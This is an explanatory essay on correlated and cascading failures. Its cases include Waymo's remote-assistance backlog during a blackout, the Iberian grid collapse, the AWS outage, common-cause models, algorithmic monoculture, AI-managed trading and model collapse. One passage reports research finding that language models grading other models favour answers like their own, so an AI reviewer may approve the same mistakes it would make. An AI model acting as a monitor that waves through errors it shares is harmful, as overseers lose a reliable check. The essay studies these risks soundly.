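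But a tester could have found part of the problem with a single car by delaying the assistant's reply by ten minutes and watching where the car waited. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that a vehicle that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, may deserve a lower classification of automation. On this view, the car had a weakness of its own, which the blackout exposed in many places at once. A HAZOP team could have found the same weakness by applying the guideword "late" to the reply. Neither method would have shown how likely a late reply was, because that depends on the whole fleet and on staffing.

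### How the backlog grows

Waymo would not tell the hearing how many remote operators it has for each car. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Outsiders therefore cannot reconstruct the actual queue, and the figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 15, so nobody waits long. At 5 pm, requests rise to 25 a minute, and the backlog starts growing by 25 − 20 = 5 requests a minute. After 55 minutes, roughly the time that passed before Waymo suspended service, 5 × 55 = 275 requests are waiting. A car that joins the queue at that point waits 275 / 20 = 13.75 minutes. An increase of only two-thirds in requests has raised the wait from almost nothing to long enough to block a street.

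The backlog depends on the gap between requests and capacity, so a small increase in staff has a large effect. If the assistants could answer 22 requests a minute, 165 would be waiting after 55 minutes and the wait would be seven and a half minutes.

The queue would also outlast the surge. If requests fell back to 15 a minute at 5:55 pm, the backlog would shrink by only five a minute and take another 55 minutes to clear. In the city's records, the largest number of reports came between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. A lingering backlog would fit this pattern, but cars returning slowly to their depots through heavy traffic could also explain it.

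The example leaves out the fact that a waiting car sends no new requests, which keeps the backlog from exceeding the number of cars, here at most 829. The backlog would stop growing well before that. If all 829 cars are moving and together send 25 requests a minute, each car sends one about every 33 minutes. Once 166 cars are waiting, the other 663 send only 20 requests a minute, which the assistants can handle, and the wait levels off at about eight minutes. The wait would reach nearly 14 minutes only if the moving cars sent requests more often as the evening went on, which is possible if they met more dark signals.

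This limit offers little protection, because it takes effect only when a fifth of the fleet is standing still. It also rises steeply with fleet size. With twice as many cars and the same staff, the backlog would level off at about 995 cars, and the wait would approach 50 minutes. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argue that companies should face extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). These estimates support their argument, provided that the requirements cover staffing as well as the cars.

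A real queue could be worse than this one because stranded cars can block each other, as Smith noticed some of the robotaxis doing. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may give permission to a car that cannot move because the car in front is still waiting for a reply. Smith suggests that this kind of jam is hard to clear if the company manages each car independently.

### Novel or foreseeable

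Waymo told the commission that the combination of circumstances presented a "novel challenge" and that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address in its current rulemaking. The first claim has some support. The confirmation rule had worked in smaller outages, and a Waymo manager told the March hearing that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Another manager, Sam Cooper, said that Waymo did not immediately cancel trips because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. But he concedes in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* that "absolutely we did not perform well" in communicating with the city.

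The city replied that widespread power cuts and earthquakes will happen, whatever companies call them. Smith described the road conditions as "unusual – but still foreseeable". Evidence from before the blackout supports this, so the judgement does not rest on hindsight alone. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency plans that considered overwhelmed remote assistants and roads obstructed by autonomous vehicles. In late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended planning for emergencies and for the loss of labour that transport systems depend on. Waymo's hotline had also had problems before. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

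The disagreement is partly about how precisely anyone needs to foresee an event. A hazard list needs only the general entry "many cars request help at once", which covers blackouts, earthquakes and much else. It doesn't need to predict a substation fire on the last Saturday before Christmas, which nobody could have been expected to do. Smith and Wansley had more or less written the general entry, so the city has the better argument. It is still disputed whether the company, the city or the state should have acted on it.

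### What Waymo changed

Waymo has added an internal alert for spikes in requests about dark signals. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so they ask for confirmation less often. In the invented example, cutting requests from 25 to below 20 a minute would have prevented the lasting backlog without extra staff. At the hearing, Waymo also described more training for the people who answer its emergency hotline and a system for prioritizing problems. It declined to say when it would increase its operational capacity.

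These measures deal mainly with blackouts, but the next large disruption came from a combination of crowds, gridlock and low batteries, without a general power cut. More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic afterwards, and some ran out of charge and needed a tow (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In a letter asking the state for stricter rules, Mayor Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff had not worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

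In November 2026, several Waymo cars stalled in heavy rain, and the company halted service for a day. The following week, the city expected storms and exceptionally high tides together, which climate scientists would call a multivariate event. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that Waymo stopped its Bay Area service in advance. Pausing service is a crude safeguard, but it works for many scenarios that nobody has listed.

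Pausing the cars in advance also has drawbacks. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping them off the roads could be a short-term answer but not a permanent one, because hospital technicians and night cleaners still have to travel. An advance pause also depends on a warning, which forecasters can give for a storm but nobody gave for the substation fire.

### A cascade in a grid planned against single failures

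Waymo's backlog built up for almost an hour, long enough for people to notice and intervene. The power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds on 28 April 2025, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity. The power industry is a useful comparison because its operators have long planned for equipment loss under a rule known as "N-1".

N stands for all the elements in service, such as power lines, transformers and generators. The rule requires the grid to stay within its safe limits after the loss of any one of them. Operators simulate these losses one at a time, and after a real loss they adjust the grid until it could withstand another. This goes further than listing the parts, because operators have to work out how each loss would affect the rest of the grid.

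The rule also keeps the number of checks manageable. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 single losses to check, but 499,500 pairs. Operators usually add some of the likelier double losses, such as two circuits on the same towers, but leave out most others. N-1 therefore protects against single losses, with time to adjust between them. It does not ensure that the grid can withstand several losses within seconds, or a condition that pushes many power plants towards disconnection together.

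POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) summarises the final report on the collapse from an expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. In the half hour before the blackout, the grid had two periods of oscillation, in which its electrical state swung back and forth. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting power lines, but this also raised the voltage in Spain and Portugal.

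From 12:32 pm the voltage rose again. Large renewable plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. These plants helped hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Their settings kept reactive power in a fixed proportion to output, so when they produced less they also absorbed less, and the voltage rose further.

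At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of the high voltage, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later it lost another 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and over the next two seconds another 928 megawatts in several regions. Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and caused more disconnections. By 12:33:19 the Spanish and Portuguese grids were losing synchronization with the rest of the European grid. Automatic defences cut off some customers as planned but could not stop the collapse.

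N-1 covers events like the loss of one transformer. But the transformer near Granada disconnected because the voltage was already too high, and the high voltage threatened other equipment at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, where one cause makes several items fail. Operators also had no realistic chance to readjust the grid in the 19 seconds before the next large loss.

Overvoltage protection disconnects equipment to prevent damage, just as a robotaxi waits for confirmation to avoid a crash. In both cases, a sensible precaution for one unit made things worse for the others. In the Iberian case, though, some equipment may not have worked as intended. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that the panel recommended stricter adherence to the disconnection settings, and this recommendation suggests that some plants had not kept to them.

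The Iberian blackout of April 2025 was both compound and cascading. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes it to many interacting factors, and PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) counts at least 15 of them in the ENTSO-E panel's report. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, denies any wrongdoing.

The head of an association of Spanish electricity companies disagrees. In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), she says Red Eléctrica failed to correct a weakness in voltage control despite several earlier alerts. Her members have an interest in blaming the operator. But if she is right about the alerts, a blackout of this kind was also foreseeable, even if its details were not.

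Copying the N-1 rule would not have been enough to solve Waymo's problem. Under that rule, a robotaxi company would check whether its service could survive the loss of one car, one depot or one remote assistance office. Waymo has said that its remote assistants received too many requests on 20 December, but has not reported losing any assistants. A more useful test would start from the number of cars that might need help at the same time, such as every car in the third of the city without power, and measure how long the last one would wait.

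## Shared dependencies and correlated failure

The stranded robotaxis all relied on one pool of remote assistants. Organisations that have never dealt with each other can also share a dependency without knowing it. Suppose ten shops rent refund agents from ten different vendors. If all the vendors build on one developer's language model and that developer has an outage, all ten shops stop paying refunds. Using models from ten different developers would prevent a single developer's outage from stopping refunds at every shop, but the models might still all misread the same ambiguous sentence about sale items and refuse the same valid claims.

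The outage is an example of concentration, where several systems stop because one supplier stops, while the misreading is an example of correlation, where systems from different suppliers make similar mistakes. People often confuse the two, and a company that hires a second supplier to deal with concentration may believe it has also dealt with correlation.

### What the insurers found

Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen make this distinction in their report of 23 November 2026, *The AI resilience challenge*. They warn that apparently separate systems may share data, architecture or decision logic, and so fail in the same way even without a common provider, according to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026). Statisticians use "correlated" more broadly, for any failures that occur together more often than they would if they were independent.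 By that definition, the outages at the ten shops are correlated too.

Concentration is easier to find than correlation because the supplier appears in a contract, or in a contract one step further back, and everybody notices when its service stops. In a correlated failure, the systems keep running, and a single shop would see only a few unhappy customers. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) reports that the pattern may emerge only through claims, complaints, regulators' actions or lawsuits at separate organisations.

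Insurers care about this because they rely on their clients' losses being mostly independent. An insurer with 100 clients, each with a 1% chance of a claim in any year, will receive one claim a year on average. If the claims are independent, it will receive more than five in a year less than once every 1,000 years. If instead a shared weakness causes all the clients a loss in the same year, one year in 100, the insurer will typically pay nothing for decades and then pay 100 claims at once. The average is still one claim a year, but the insurer needs far larger reserves.

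The report sorts AI risks into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread. The examples in this table are illustrations:

| Zone | Type of risk | Example with refund agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited losses with an understandable cause | One shop's agent overpays because the policy record is out of date |
| 2 | An identifiable cause that can affect many companies | A model developer's outage stops the agents at ten shops |
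| 3 | Errors that are hard to explain, with unclear liability | An agent refuses valid claims, and neither the shop nor the vendor can work out why |
| 4 | Systemic losses whose causes and scale are very hard to determine in advance | Agents from many vendors refuse valid claims across the retail trade |

The report is more useful for its concepts than as evidence of how often such failures happen. The researchers interviewed 50 experts, 36 of them Zurich executives, and the insurer commissioned the study, according to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the report does not measure the frequency or cost of systemic AI failures. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) adds that it gives no failure probabilities for the zones. Zurich had conceded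 in a May 2026 blog post, *How to navigate a safe AI transformation*, that correlated failures, concentration and cascades are the hardest AI risks to measure.

Claims data are also inconclusive. Resilience (2026), a cyber insurer, reported no losses from AI-specific attacks in the first half of 2026. Losses through vendors fell to 2.3% of its total, from 33.5% a year earlier. These figures cover only one insurer's clients and mainly concern attacks, not shared mistakes. Losses through shared suppliers also tend to be rare and large, so one half-year with few such losses is weak evidence about the next.

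### The Amazon outage of October 2025

The evidence on concentration is much better. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had an outage of about 14 and a half hours in its Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates it from 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 to 2:20 pm the next day.

The outage began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use. Programs reach it by a name, which the domain name system (DNS) translates into numerical addresses. Two types of automated process keep these addresses up to date. The DNS Planner monitors the machines that receive DynamoDB's traffic and regularly writes a new plan for distributing it. DNS Enactors put the plans into effect. AWS ran three Enactors independently so that updates would continue if one failed.

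On 19 October, the processes interacted in an unlucky order:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and started to apply it, but it ran unusually slowly.
2. The Planner went on producing newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was by then out of date.
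4. The faster Enactor began a routine clean-up of old plans and deleted the one that the slow Enactor had just put into effect.

The deletion removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the records in a state the automation could not repair, so engineers had to intervene. No process had any fault except slowness. The conflict also required at least two Enactors, which AWS had installed for safety. An added safety feature similarly caused the meltdown at the Fermi reactor.

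DynamoDB's errors ended at 2:40 am, but the outage continued for almost 12 more hours. The system that manages AWS's rental servers needs DynamoDB to renew its leases on the physical machines, and many leases had lapsed. When the database returned, the system had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. Customers could not reliably start new servers until mid-morning. Servers that did start received their network settings late, so automatic health checks rejected some that were working properly. This caused connection errors at AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, between 5:30 am and 2:09 pm.

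Other services failed, including Lambda, which runs small programs on demand, and the software behind many companies' call centres. Some customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, could not run queries in any region for a time, because the software looked up user groups in Northern Virginia wherever the customer was. Amazon reported that the outage also hit its own shopping site and AWS's customer support. The support site switched to another region as planned and could bypass an account database that did not respond, but the database returned wrong information instead, which locked some customers out.

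AWS's own history made this general scenario foreseeable. A DynamoDB failure in September 2015 had also affected services that depended on it, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* describes how, in July 2024, one internal unit of a data-streaming service degraded and disrupted Lambda, Redshift and at least five other services for almost seven hours. A customer could have listed a Northern Virginia outage as a hazard without knowing about Planners and Enactors.

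It is harder for a customer to find out which of its suppliers depend on that region, because two AI products with different names may use the same model or the same cloud. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, warns that an incident at one important provider of IT or AI services could quickly affect several institutions (Inside IT's *Finma warnt den Finanzplatz vor KI-Risiken*). An expert panel at the Bank of England, which includes staff from Amazon and Microsoft, expects companies' use of AI to grow faster than their ability to replace their AI providers, according to HeadTopics' *Bank of England*.

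AI may also make organisations more likely to change the same software at the same time. FINMA has found that new models detect weaknesses in banks' systems much faster, so banks need many more security patches. Hurried updates are also risky. In 2024, a faulty update to a cybersecurity product disabled about 8.5 million devices worldwide, though AI was not involved.

### The beta-factor model

A supplier's outage is an extreme case because it stops everything that depends on the supplier. Even a small shared cause can remove most of the benefit of a backup. Suppose the shop runs two checks on each refund, and each check misses 1% of errors. If the checks are independent, one in 10,000 errors gets past both (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

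The beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed in 1975 for nuclear plants, is a simple way to include common-cause failures, like the high-voltage disconnections in Spain, in a calculation. It divides the misses of each check into two parts. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that defeat both checks together, and the rest occurs independently. If p is the probability that one check misses an error, then:

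P(both miss) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, β is 0.1 and the probability that both checks miss for that cause is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each check misses independently with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so the probability that both do is 0.009² = 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, or about one in 925, which is nearly eleven times the figure for independent checks. The shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total.

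The same method shows what a third check would add, if a shared cause defeats all three:

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Missed by two checks | Missed by three checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,904 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

With a β of 10%, the third check adds almost no protection. The shop would do much better to find the shared cause and remove it. For example, both checks might read the refund window from the same policy record. A mistake in that record would then defeat every check that relies on it, however many the shop adds.

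The β-factor model is often too pessimistic with three or more checks, because a shared cause may defeat only some of them. It also needs a value for β, which nuclear engineers can estimate from decades of equipment failures, but AI checks have no comparable history. Aviation engineers look for shared causes directly, in a separate common-cause analysis.

One in 925 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1 between the two checks. The arithmetic doesn't depend on why the misses coincide, so two models from unrelated companies would produce the same result if the same cases happened to be difficult for both.

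### Algorithmic monoculture

A field planted with a single variety of wheat can lose its whole crop to one disease. By analogy, writers on AI call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan first formalised the idea in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), showing that a shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions overall even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces and never breaks down.

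In their model, two firms hire from the same group of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the remaining candidate it ranks highest. A firm can get its ranking from its own human assessor, whose errors are independent of those of the other firm's assessor, or from a common algorithm. If both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, including its errors.

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Human assessors are most likely to produce the correct order, and each swap of neighbouring candidates needed to reach another order makes that order half as likely. The algorithm makes slightly fewer errors, because each swap multiplies the likelihood by 0.46 instead of 0.5. As a result, the algorithm puts the best candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for a human assessor.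 The average value of a firm's hire is then:

| Method the firm uses | Other firm uses a human assessor | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Human assessor | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. They then get 1.236 each, less than the 1.241 they would have had with two human assessors. If the shared ranking puts the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person, but with separate assessors the second firm to choose may correct the first firm's mistake. The best candidate is left without a job 12.7% of the time under the shared algorithm and 11.6% of the time with two humans.

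The loss in this example is less than 0.5%. If the algorithm were accurate enough to rank the best candidate first 64% of the time, the average hire would be worth about 1.27 and both firms would gain from sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan therefore show that accuracy alone does not justify a shared algorithm, but they do not show that sharing is usually harmful.

Either firm would probably miss the problem in a hazard analysis, because it would correctly conclude that the algorithm ranks candidates better than its own staff do. Synchronised selling in financial markets can arise similarly, when many traders follow sensible but similar rules.

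### How often different models make the same mistake

The two firms in the model knew they were using the same algorithm. Experiments give companies little reason to be confident that using different language models will avoid monoculture.

Long before language models existed, software engineers tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 separate versions of the same program, and ran each version on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, far more than would be expected if they had failed independently. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and students working separately made mistakes in the same places.

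*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for language models. The researchers compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and a task in which models screened job applicants' CVs. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that picked at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

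Models agreed more often when they came from the same developer or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different developers. This makes diversity harder for a company to achieve, because the obvious approach is to combine the best models from competing developers.

It is less clear why accurate models agree. They may have learned the same errors from similar training data. But according to the paper, some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, so better models might choose them without sharing any flaw. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share errors, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as making the same error.

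The 60% figure is also not an estimate of β. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about ten questions and might give the same wrong answer on six. If the same questions are difficult for both, they might both be wrong on 60 and give the same wrong answer on 36. The agreement rate is 60% in both cases, but the second pair would be a much worse choice for the shop's two checks. Measuring agreement when either model is wrong does distinguish the two pairs (about 3% and 26%). The researchers also used this measure in the paper's appendix and found similar patterns.

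Goel and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their measure of similarity also accounts for correct answers and the probability each model gives to each option. They found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Models that graded other models' answers also tended to favour those similar to themselves. If the shop used a language model to review its refund agent, the reviewer might therefore approve the same mistakes it would have made itself.

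Both studies support the warning that using different suppliers does not guarantee independent errors. They do not show how much harm correlated errors cause, because they used mostly test questions and did not measure losses at companies.

### When a common supplier is safer

The case for diversity has a serious weakness because many small suppliers may each be less reliable than one large one. A company whose only downtime in 2025 was the Amazon outage would have been online for 99.83% of the year. A small shop running its own server might easily do worse.

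Suppose each of ten shops has its own server and is offline for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. If they all move to a cloud provider that is offline for 0.1% of the year, each shop is offline for about nine hours, and their combined downtime falls from 876 hours to 88. But all ten shops are now offline at the same time, which would almost never have happened with separate servers.

The better arrangement depends on whether simultaneous failure is worse than the same failures spread over time. For refunds, it usually isn't, because a customer who cannot get a refund today can try again tomorrow, whether or not the other nine shops' systems are working. Simultaneous failure matters much more for hospitals, because patients turned away from one emergency department need another to be open. Payment systems are similar, since a shopper whose card doesn't work can use another only if it runs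 on a different network.

Diversity also adds interfaces that can fail. A shop with two model suppliers, for instance, needs software to switch between them. If one supplier is unavailable 0.1% of the time and the switching software 0.05% of the time, adding a backup roughly halves the downtime. If the switching software is unavailable 0.2% of the time, the shop would have less downtime with a single supplier. The Amazon outage included problems of this type. For example, the Enactors conflicted with each other, and the support site switched regions correctly but still locked people out.

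The independence of checks often matters more than their quality. Two checks that each miss 1% of errors, with a β of 10%, together miss one error in 925. Replacing one of them with a fully independent check that misses 5% would reduce this to one in 2,000. Even if the independent check missed almost 11%, the new pair would do as well as the original. For the shop, a simple program that compares the purchase date with the refund window may therefore add more protection than a second excellent language model, provided the program does not take the window from the same faulty record.

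Zurich advises companies to map their AI dependencies beyond direct suppliers, and to test whether they can override AI decisions, switch to alternatives and keep critical work going. A supplier map can reveal reliance on the same few suppliers, but not whether two unconnected models misread the same sentence. To find that out, a company has to give both models the same cases, with known answers, and count the cases that both get wrong.

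Detecting whether checks fail together takes more test cases than a company might expect. Suppose two checks each miss 1% of errors. A test with 1,000 known errors should produce about 0.1 joint misses if the checks are independent and one if β is 10%, a difference too small to detect reliably. With 10,000 known errors, the expected numbers are one and eleven.

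## Feedback loops and slow accumulation

A blind spot shared by two refund checks is there from the day the shop switches them on. Other harms are too small to notice at first and grow while the system runs. Some grow through a feedback loop, as when a glowing review led the agent in Amla's story to grant refunds more freely. Others grow because many small changes add up.

A loop's gain is the factor by which it multiplies a deviation on each pass. Suppose each undeserved refund leads, through the reviews it earns, to an average of 1.1 undeserved refunds the following week. After 20 weeks, the weekly number has grown by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. With a gain of 0.9, it falls to 0.9²⁰, or about an eighth, of its starting value.

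A loop with a gain below 1 can still be expensive. With a gain of 0.9, the first refund and those that follow from it cost the shop 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … times the first refund alone, which approaches 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 times. With a gain of 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it.

Short tests distinguish these cases poorly. A gain of 1.1 raises the weekly number by only a third after three weeks, an increase that could easily be mistaken for the effect of a busy month.

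### Two booksellers on Amazon

In spring 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a classic 1992 book that was out of print. Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) that used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies was listed at $1,730,045.91. The next day, both sellers of new copies were asking nearly $2.8 million.

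Eisen worked out the pattern by watching the page. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. The loop's gain was therefore 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% a day. At that rate, a price starting at $135 would have taken about 51 days to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath then noticed. The next day its price was $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97.

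Both rules make commercial sense. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else selling it new. Eisen's guess is that bordeebook did not have a copy, and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer at a price that would cover buying one elsewhere. Each program would also have passed a test against a rival whose price stayed the same:

| Program | Rival | Gain of the loop | Result |
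|---|---|---|---|
| Profnath's | Seller with a fixed price | 0, because the rival does not respond | Settles just below the rival |
| Bordeebook's | Seller with a fixed price | 0 | Settles 27% above the rival |
| Profnath's | Another program with profnath's rule | 0.997 | Prices halve about every 204 rounds |
| Profnath's | Bordeebook's | 1.268 | Prices double about every three rounds |

The gain therefore depends on both sellers' rules, and neither seller could have calculated it from its own rule alone. Against a rival that undercuts by 0.17%, any markup above about 0.17% makes the price rise indefinitely, so Bordeebook's markup did not need to be large.

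The harm was trivial. Eisen noted that neither program capped its price, and a cap in either one would have prevented most of the harm. But a seller who considers only how its own program could fail may not think to add a cap, because the program always follows its rule.

### Synchronised selling by AI-managed portfolios

Share prices also respond to trading rules that respond to share prices. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market in which AI agents manage part of the money, to find out when they would deepen a fall. The market consists of 20 large American companies' shares, and its underlying movements come from real daily returns between 1990 and 2022. Each simulated day has four steps:

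1. Each agent forms a view of which shares will do well. Part of the view is common to all AI models, part is specific to the model's provider, and part depends on the client.
2. If the client talks to the agent that day, the agent adjusts the mix of shares. Clients do this more often after large market moves.
3. An automatic risk check runs for every client. Half the agents reduce their shareholdings when volatility (the size of recent price swings) exceeds a target, and three in ten halve them once the client's portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak.
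4. The agents' trades move prices, and the next day's risk checks use the new prices.

Kohli's main measure is the five-day fall, caused by the agents' own trading, that is exceeded only 1% of the time. This fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Agents that checked and traded continuously caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by a conventional automated adviser that held the same views but reviewed clients monthly, on staggered dates. The estimates are rough, since the ratio at a 5% share was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79.

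The loop gain in the model is the extra fall that the agents' selling causes for each 1% that prices have already fallen. In the simplest version, Kohli writes it as

κ = π × ε × λ × α / D

where α is the share of the market that agents manage, π is the fraction of that money under a selling rule, ε is how much the rule sells for a given fall, λ is how strongly selling moves prices, and D is the depth of the market. An initial fall then grows to 1 / (1 − κ) times its size. It doubles at a gain of 0.5 and becomes 20 times as large at 0.95.

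Nothing close to that happened in the full simulation. There, as in many studies of real markets, four times as much selling moves prices only about twice as far, so each additional sale has less effect. Even when Kohli made price moves proportional to the amount sold and gave every agent a selling rule, the estimated gain reached only 0.06, enough to enlarge a fall by about 6%. Most of the damage seems to come from many agents selling at once on the same signal, which is a common cause in the previous section's terms, and little from selling that sets off more selling.

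This helps to explain the study's most surprising result, which concerns model concentration. In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use. Replacing that market with ten equal providers made almost no difference to market-wide selling, because the agents' views mostly move money from one share to another. A market-wide fall requires them all to hold fewer shares at once, and the risk checks make them do that whichever model they use. Concentration mattered a great deal, however, when false information reached a single provider:

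| Event | Effect of model concentration |
|---|---|
| Market-wide selling | None detected: ten equal providers changed the bad five-day fall by +0.2%, with a margin of 5% |
| False information reaches every provider | Almost none: a fall of 1.22% with today's shares and 1.28% with ten equal providers |
| False information reaches one provider | Large: a fall of 1.05% if it serves 80% of agents, 0.67% if it serves 40% and 0.19% if it serves 10% |

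Kohli also concludes that concentration causes crowding in individual shares, but the figures support this only weakly. Having ten equal providers reduced measured crowding by 1% to 5%, while tailoring views more closely to each client reduced it by 10% to 15%.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) lists a variety of models among its defences against synchronised selling. Kohli's results also favour variety against the threat this paper addresses, deliberate attacks on a shared model, so the disagreement between the two is only apparent. Both recommend limiting how much agents can trade together.

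The most effective measures in the simulation changed the rules instead of the models. Giving agents different volatility targets and thresholds reduced the bad five-day fall by 52%, and spreading their trades over five days reduced it by 24%. Both measures together with a cap on total trading reduced it by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. Each client still has a risk limit, but the limits no longer all take effect at the same time.

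A regulator who watched ordinary volatility would see very little of this effect. Over ten simulated years, annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when agents managed 15% of the market. The effect appears in fast crashes. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, they deepened a fall of about 40% by 8.6 percentage points. They did not deepen the slower decline of 2008, because they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

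The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its agents follow fixed rules instead of running on language models. It also leaves out traders who could soften a crash by buying when the agents sell, or worsen it by selling ahead of them. The finding on concentration is therefore a good reason to examine risk rules as well as suppliers, but it does not yet justify dropping concerns about suppliers.

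### Model collapse

A slower loop may run through the text used to train language models. Much of that text comes from the web, and models now write some of it, so later models learn partly from the output of earlier ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning about this, and it defines model collapse as a process in which generated data pollute the next generation's training set. Models first lose rare material, and later produce output that bears little resemblance to the original data.

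The researchers tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on a collection of Wikipedia text, had it write a collection of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models still learned part of the task but did worse on real text. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a passage about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

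Rare material disappears because each generation of models is trained on a limited sample. If one sentence in 1,000 is about an obscure subject, a random sample of 1,000 sentences has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of leaving it out. A model trained only on that sample cannot pass the subject on to the next generation through its output.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argued that the result depends on discarding old data. If synthetic text accumulates alongside real text and later models train on both, the errors stop growing. As a simplified example, suppose each model only has to estimate a population's average height. Model 1 uses 100 real heights, then generates 100 artificial ones around its estimate. If each later model uses only the artificial heights from the model before it, each adds a new sampling error as large as the first. By model 20, the variance of the estimate,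 a measure of its expected error, is 20 times model 1's.

If model 2 instead averages all 200 heights, the new error has half the weight. Variance depends on the square of the weight, so it rises by a quarter of its original value. Model 3 adds a ninth, model 4 adds a sixteenth, and the total after 20 models is 1.60 times the original. However many models follow, the total stays below π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original, the number in the title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024).

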